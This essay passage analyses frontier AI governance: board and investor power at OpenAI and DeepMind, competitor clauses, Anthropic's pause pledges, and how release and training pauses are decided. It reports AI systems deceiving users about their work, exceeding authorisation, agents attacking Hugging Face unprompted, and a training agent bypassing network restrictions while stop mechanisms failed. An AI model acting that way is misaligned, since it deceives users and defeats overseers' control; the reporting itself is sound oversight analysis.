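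DeepMind's researchers could resign, and several left to start companies. But Google owned the laboratory's software and computers, and DeepMind could not pay its own way. In its accounts for 2019, DeepMind reported that Alphabet had waived a debt of about £1.1 billion. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money on that scale, and no rival had a licence to its work like the one Microsoft had to OpenAI's. In both cases, the company that paid for the computers had great influence, which helped to defeat OpenAI's board and allowed Google to avoid creating one at DeepMind.

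The talks were private, so it is hard to say how close they came to succeeding. The founders may also have wanted independence for ordinary reasons, such as more say over budgets and products. Either way, the owner had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for, and no outsider could force it to.

### The dispute over nonprofit control

OpenAI's next test came before two attorneys general. In late 2024 the company explored a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit with a charitable portfolio. Altman argued that the existing structure no longer suited the mission (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). Investors were also pressing for change. The Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but reserved the right to halve that total if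 OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Former employees, academics and AI researchers objected in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*. They asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California how giving up control could serve the charity's purpose. The subsidiary's operating agreement supported their case because it put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI had also written in 2023 that it did not need to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, which weakened the argument that it had to restructure to keep up with competitors. Frazier points out that courts in both states can consider such statements when they interpret an organisation's founding articles.

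On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had reached the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general were harder to escape than a board, because even if staff moved to another company, the charity's assets would remain under public supervision whoever ran it. If OpenAI had converted over their objections, it would have risked a lawsuit that could undo the transaction, and few investors would want to put billions into a company facing that risk.

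The outcome is good evidence that the attorneys general had influence. They had the power to intervene, and the company named its talks with them as a reason for changing course. It is less clear how much investors lost as a result. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. He and others complained in a second letter that the new plan dropped the limit on investors' profits and did not clearly put the mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general partly addressed the second complaint in October 2025, when they obtained terms requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, but the profit limit was gone. Investors therefore got much of what they wanted without ending the nonprofit's control, which may be why they accepted the compromise.

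### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. By the time of the trial, he had narrowed the jury's part of the case to two main claims. He alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had used money given for a public purpose for private ends, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited from this at the charity's expense. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) lists the remedies he sought: up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, an end to the for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI replied that Musk had favoured a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of his own firm, xAI.

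On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

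The jury found that the claims were filed too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis based on the court filings, explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop after that finding. OpenAI therefore won without a court approving its conversion. Donors and founders who might bring similar claims learned that they need to sue soon after a company changes its structure, when the consequences may still be hard to see.

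Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Part of the case was still open, so he first needed the trial judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. As of 10 August 2026, Mondaq had found neither such a judgment nor a notice of appeal. Reports that year of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. If Musk appeals, he may struggle, because the judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding on timing, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

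The unresolved claims are about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by making exclusive deals on technology and computing power and by restricting where OpenAI's investors could put their money. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

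### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Many people blame the board's failure in November 2023 on how the directors carried out Altman's firing. Sutskever, who voted for it, testified that the board had rushed, lacked experience and received poor legal advice. The directors had a long document describing Altman's conduct, but the staff saw only one vague sentence. They had no permanent successor ready and had not prepared Microsoft for the news. On this view, the directors could have held out if they had published their evidence, secured the support of senior managers and reached an understanding with Microsoft, their main supplier.

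The opposing view is that preparation would have made little difference because no board can resist its staff and its funders at once. Sutskever's conduct is also the best evidence for this view. He had gathered the evidence against Altman himself and needed no persuading, yet he signed the letter because he feared for the company. Murati knew far more about Altman's conduct than most employees did, and she wanted him to stay. Her request for a fuller justification gives some support to the view that better preparation would have helped, but the board's case may also have been too weak, and employees could have read all 52 pages and still reasonably preferred Altman.

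The witnesses had interests of their own and were recalling events from two and a half years earlier. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and Murati now runs a competing company. Messages that employees sent during the crisis would be better evidence, especially if they showed how many people were ready to resign before Microsoft made its offer. If most were, the directors' main problem was with their own staff, but if support for the letter grew mainly after the offer, Microsoft's money and computers mattered more. Microsoft's internal plans might show whether it could have absorbed hundreds of researchers within weeks, or whether the board gave in to a threat that would have been hard to carry out.

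The strongest test would be another dismissal in which the board gave detailed reasons, had a successor in place and held contracts that guaranteed computing power. If the staff still left and the board still gave way, poor preparation would no longer be a plausible explanation. The 2025 dispute is evidence against the broadest version of the pessimistic view, since investors accepted nonprofit control when two public officials backed it.

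Dismissing a popular chief executive is also a far greater provocation than blocking one release. Few employees would give up their shares and projects over a delay of several weeks, and a rival would gain little by offering to rebuild a model that was about to come out anyway. So a board that could not sustain its dismissal of Altman in November 2023 might still be able to hold back model M. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to hold back a release. If it blocked one that management wanted, and the staff and investors stayed, that would be better evidence about release decisions than Altman's dismissal and reinstatement.

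## How money and competition bear on the decision

Anyone who can hold back a model also knows roughly what the delay will cost. When Anthropic listed its shares, it had to disclose much of the information needed to estimate that cost, including its revenue, its contracts and the risks it saw from competitors.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. New models bring in most of the growth. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic attributed customers' usage, and therefore revenue, to new models in a draft of its prospectus. It also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Customers notice when a rival has something better.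 Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Computing contracts add to the pressure because Anthropic signed them years before it could know what its safety tests would find. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report of figures from Reuters, puts the commitments at at least $518 billion over ten years. For about 80 per cent of this, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay even if it does not use the capacity. Other totals differ because they count different things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future leases, while Mowshowitz gives about $800 billion for all computing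 commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Revenue varies with customers' use, but these bills do not. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the capital behind frontier AI is a bet on speed that prevents the companies from slowing down. I think this conclusion is too strong for a short delay, since Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October and can use idle training capacity to serve customers. It is more plausible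 for a slowdown of a year or two, which would reduce growth below what the contracts assume.

Staff who recommend or approve a release usually own shares in the company. A 0.001 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth about $11 million at the offer price, and a 7 per cent move in the share price would change that by $770,000 in a day. The founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, so the effect on them should be smaller.

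Investors can't vote Anthropic's founders out, but they can pay less for new shares. A low share price also makes it harder to attract staff with stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status. Private funding rounds create similar pressure. According to a magazine feature copied on Readwise, in early 2025 Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and competitors were rushing out their own models, while Dario Amodei was closing a round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. It would have been an awkward time for a safety team to ask for another month.

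Developers also fear falling behind. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally follow six to twelve months later. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A lead may also grow by itself if each model helps to build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that this process is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei has called the full version, in which people take no part in building the next model, "dangerous and ill-advised". Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to automate as much of its research as it can short of full automation, though nobody has defined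 precisely where that point lies.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also each include a competitor clause in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a developer relax its own safeguards, or continue its work, because its rivals do.

A clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a model with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition sets a minimum, but the minimum falls if the least careful rival weakens its safeguards.

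Google DeepMind's clause is much looser. In the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" others in the field adopt similar ones. It set no minimum safeguards that it would keep regardless, and it did not promise to announce a change. The company reasons that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone has them. For example, a company that spends heavily to protect its model weights does little to protect the public if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

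Under its clause from February 2026, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, just as OpenAI itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own.

### Calculating marginal risk

Defenders of these clauses usually argue that a company's restraint achieves little if someone else releases an equally dangerous model. This can be true, but it is easy to apply the argument to only half of the decision.

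Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000 in the same units. The expected harm is 20, twice the benefit, so the developer should withhold the model. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will release an equal model anyway. The developer's release then makes a difference only in the other 20 per cent of cases. Its added expected harm is 4 and its added expected benefit is 2, so the developer should still withhold the model.

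| What the developer counts | Harm | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 20 | 10 | Withhold |
| Harm and benefit, both discounted for the rival | 4 | 2 | Withhold |
| Discounted harm, but its own revenue of 10 in full | 4 | 10 | Release |

A company that withholds M loses the revenue from it because customers will buy the rival's model instead, which makes the last row tempting. For the world, though, most of that revenue only moves from one company to another. A developer that discounts the harm but counts its revenue in full will release M whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to appear. If it discounts both by the same proportion, the prospect of a rival weakens the case against release but can never reverse it.

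The example assumes that the models are equal in capability, safeguards and timing, and that a second equal model adds neither harm nor benefit. It also assumes that the rival's decision does not depend on M, and that expected values are a fair way to weigh a small chance of a very large loss. Several of these assumptions can fail:

- Two models may go wrong separately, for instance if each could escape its developer's control. M would then add the full harm of 20 even if the rival appeared, while its added benefit might still be 2.
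- The rival may be hurrying because it expects M. If withholding M cut the rival's probability from 0.8 to 0.5, M's added harm would be 10 and its added benefit 5.
- M may be safer than the rival's model. Suppose the rival's carries an expected harm of 40 and M would take half of its users. If harm is proportional to use, releasing M lowers the total expected harm from 32 to 28.

The last case is the best argument for a competitor clause. To rely on it, a developer needs evidence that its model is safer and that users would switch to it, not just that a competitor exists.

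### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the deployment of new models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the document that bound the company. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI. A revision in October 2024 also let Anthropic consider lower safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

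Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are goals it sets and grades itself against. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry.

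Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It also argued that developers often can't tell from tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023.

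Over a year earlier, Karnofsky (2024) had made a more general case for changing such policies. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argued that companies should treat their safety commitments as first versions to try out and improve. He thought critics should focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour than on how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the open questions. On this view, a company can reasonably replace a promise that has turned out not to work.

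Critics reply that Anthropic made the promise when it had less to lose by keeping it. Tech Trenches notes that the company was worth about $4 billion in 2023. By May 2026, three months after the change, investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus with its third level of protections, ASL-3, before fully defining the fourth. It had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised.

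I think the critics have a stronger case against the wording of the new promise than against Anthropic's conduct. When leading developers are a few months apart, a company can nearly always say it has no significant lead, so the promise will rarely require it to stop. But Anthropic never announced a pause under the old pledge. After dropping it, the company held Mythos back until June, which by Amodei's account likely lost it much of a several-month lead, and then delayed its next training run. Management chose to wait both times, and if it had gone ahead, nobody could have pointed to a broken promise.

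### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

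Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some forms of cooperation in the second step would need government support because competition law could prevent them, according to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*. He considered the third step the hardest.

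Competitors mostly agreed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded assessors, and Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, developers could still use those capabilities internally, including to build the next model, which was half of Amodei's worry. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

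Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. In November it went further than it had in September by delaying its next training run. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

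| Measure | Who has committed to it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI | The company alone |
| A delay of at least six weeks before the next training run | Anthropic | The company alone |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic, as a trial | The company alone |
| A similar wait of 60 to 90 days | No one | A law covering all frontier developers |
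| Common limits on the pace of progress | No one | Agreement among companies, with government support |
| A slowdown that includes China | No one | Agreement between governments and a way to verify it |

On the day Amodei's second essay was published, OpenAI said in a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement had no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

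*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting companies set the pace at all. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives push the industry towards the worst outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection is strongest for the measures that Anthropic alone controls. During the 14-day wait, for example, it decides what counts as safety research. Amodei largely concedes this in his second essay, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His commitments so far are consistent both with sincere concern and with a company that will slow down only as far as its business allows.

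### What Anthropic tells investors about delay

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Tech Trenches quotes a further warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In the earlier draft, the company had said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety had to compete with computing power and staff for limited funds. Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

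Amodei's essays give a different impression. He wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit", and Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. But a prospectus has to list what could go wrong for shareholders, so some difference in tone is unavoidable. Anthropic also warned investors that it might misjudge whether a model is safe enough to release. It added that models might develop too quickly for adequate safeguards, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors therefore know that either caution or haste could cost them money, but the prospectus gives them little basis for predicting which to expect.

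### Can safety sell?

Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. It has good commercial reasons to think so, since businesses don't want a model that leaks their data or breaks into someone else's systems, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits and new regulation.

Amodei says that hiring can also spread responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, he says. He calls this a "race to the top", and it works best when the most careful company is also the leading one. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that must lead to spread good practices must also race, and that its rivals will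 copy the racing too. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they think it will help them get hired.

Amodei has a stake in the account he gives, but OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors soon after Anthropic made the same promise, which is some evidence that companies do match each other. That measure was fairly inexpensive, and it is harder to find a case in which a developer matched a rival's costly delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests that customers respond quickly to a better model.

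Customers also pay mainly for the safety they can notice. They can tell when a model ignores instructions or exposes their files, but not whether the developer filtered the model's training tasks carefully or uses a riskier version in-house. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Anthropic warned that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. Its competitors therefore share the benefit of its caution, while it alone bears the cost of waiting.

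## How a test result becomes a decision to release, pause or withhold

A developer that writes its safety framework early can decide what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished model to sell. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models, describes much the same sequence in three of the first frameworks. Staff try to find out everything a model can do, compare the results with a threshold and add safeguards. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company halts deployment or development. The three developers had not yet said who would check that they followed these steps, only that they meant to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

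### Testing and approval at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had trained model M. The company's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Staff would run automated tests, have experts try to elicit the most M could do, and compare the results with the threshold definitions.

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at this level, got a perfect score on one benchmark. Staff worried that the model had seen the answers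 in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also watched it break through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, though nobody had defined how many systems count as "many". This was a cautious reading of the results. A company that wanted to avoid the stricter rules could have asked for more examples.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Staff therefore write one report on M's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which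 judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release that leadership has approved. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the board also had a veto in the first version of the framework. But M can be released without approval from the committee or the board, so they can stop it only if they notice a problem and act.

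OpenAI publishes its findings with each release but doesn't routinely publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders can't count how often leadership has rejected one. They also can't tell how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch what the model lets through, and OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for selected users. The company judged that this was enough but didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

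A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has applied parts of this procedure to legal duties in California and the European Union since May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. The newer document covers the company's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it.

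### Approval at the other developers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated executive called the responsible scaling officer decide whether to deploy a model. Under the May 2025 version of the company's policy, they received separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and could ask staff and outside experts for comments. If they decided to deploy, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists escalation to the board and the trust for high-risk cases.

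The trustees would therefore have had notice of a release, which the charter doesn't guarantee them. But the policy required only notice, not consent, so the release would have gone ahead even if the board was divided. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became responsible scaling officer in 2024, and from then on both signatures came from the group that now controls the general vote.

Google DeepMind starts earlier, with an alert threshold that a model should trip before it reaches a dangerous level. Staff then write a response plan, and the company's framework calls for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve it. The framework names three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or", and outsiders cannot tell in advance which one will decide or what happens if two disagree. A council that approves a plan has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only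 recommends. If a model has reached a dangerous level, one of these bodies must also find its safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks in 2025 with shorter descriptions of who decides. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, staff must argue to the executives responsible for AI governance that a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each danger. It also set numerical pass marks, which is unusual. A model passed one of them if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a public honesty test. Numerical marks are easy to check, but a model could pass this one and still deceive people very often.

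| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee; the company's directors | System card |
| Anthropic | Safety staff and invited reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board of directors | System card and regular risk reports |
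| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | One or more internal councils | Google's management | Model card, sometimes with a separate safety report |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers | A leadership team | Zuckerberg | Model card or similar report |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Chief executive | Model card or similar report |
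| xAI | Risk owners | Not clearly specified | Musk | Model card |

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release days or weeks beforehand. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* relays its account in detail. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what people want.

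The model sometimes deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorisation by going ahead with tasks without asking the user, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the second failing. An agent should stay within its scope but also keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what she called laziness. A model that gives up less easily will also try more ways round an obstacle, including ways nobody authorised, so the improvement and the failing may have had the same cause. If so, OpenAI rejected the model partly because of a trait that customers would otherwise have paid for.

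Neither failing corresponds to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for deception, but both could still have mattered under it. When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it said that safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as misuse by people, and it relied partly on the model's good behaviour. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Worse behaviour in a successor with similar cyber skills would have weakened the case for releasing it. Jain did not say whether this reasoning decided the outcome, and she gave no pass mark. OpenAI may simply have refused to release a model that was less aligned than the one it would replace.

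In an interview with the Journal, Jain explained OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision to other outlets later the same day, 28 September. The company's annual developer conference, where it had launched products in earlier years, was the next day. OpenAI's practice of publishing findings with each release doesn't cover models it withholds, so the public has a few sentences from Jain instead of the pages of results a system card would have given.

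The press accounts attribute the decision to the company. They don't describe a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, name the executive who accepted it or mention a review by the board's committee. Perhaps the company followed the full procedure and the group advised against release. It is equally possible that Jain's team never submitted the model because it had failed an earlier check, in which case the committee would have had nothing to overrule. Minutes of the group's meeting, if it held one, would settle the question.

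OpenAI's explanations also differ slightly. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Refusing harmful requests differs from staying within an authorised task. He may have been imprecise, or the model may have had a third weakness that Jain didn't mention.

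It is also unclear what became of the model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. In November the company wrote of "holding back" GPT-6.1 Astra while it needed more time, which sounds less final than the word "scrapped" in many headlines. Developers usually make a product by further training a base model, the network from the first and most expensive stage of training. OpenAI could retrain the same base model to be more honest and release the result under another name. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra would then have cost the company some weeks of sales and a round of training, but not its investment in the base model.

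### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also interrupted training twice in the months around that decision. Both times an accident came first.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let individual projects resume as staff checked them. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

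The framework gave OpenAI a reason to act, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, but it didn't determine how long to pause or which runs to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said that capabilities had been advancing faster and that OpenAI had promised to step in when they outpaced its safety work. OpenAI also reported large costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

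That monitoring came with a new rule on who may stop a run. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule lets people well below the chief executive stop training and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

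OpenAI's systems for stopping a training run failed in a real incident on 20 September. An agent in training had to find a particular person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length from the company's report. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were then confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The August rule applied to training with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The agent's model was probably one of these, in which case the staff took five times as long as the rule allowed.

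OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The headline of *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) stressed that the agents had escaped again, after the company had already upgraded its security because of Hugging Face. Training resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's later account, puts the pause at 11 days, which is the time from the incident to the restart. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of its frontier work may have been paused for less than 11 days. OpenAI never resumed training the model involved in the incident.

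OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For frontier research, output also stops if the control itself fails. This addresses the slow mechanism but does less about the confusion, because a person or a monitoring system still has to give the order.

The pauses are better documented than the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders know what set off the September pause, what conditions had to be met before work could restart, and when it restarted, but they know little about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision beyond the two failings. The pauses also interrupted OpenAI's most important internal work and went further than was needed to avoid selling a faulty product. But an attack on another company had already brought OpenAI legal and political trouble, and a second attack during training could have done it far more harm than losing 11 days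 of work. The evidence that OpenAI's procedure worked is therefore strongest on detection and weakest on independence, because the management that wanted the models trained also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

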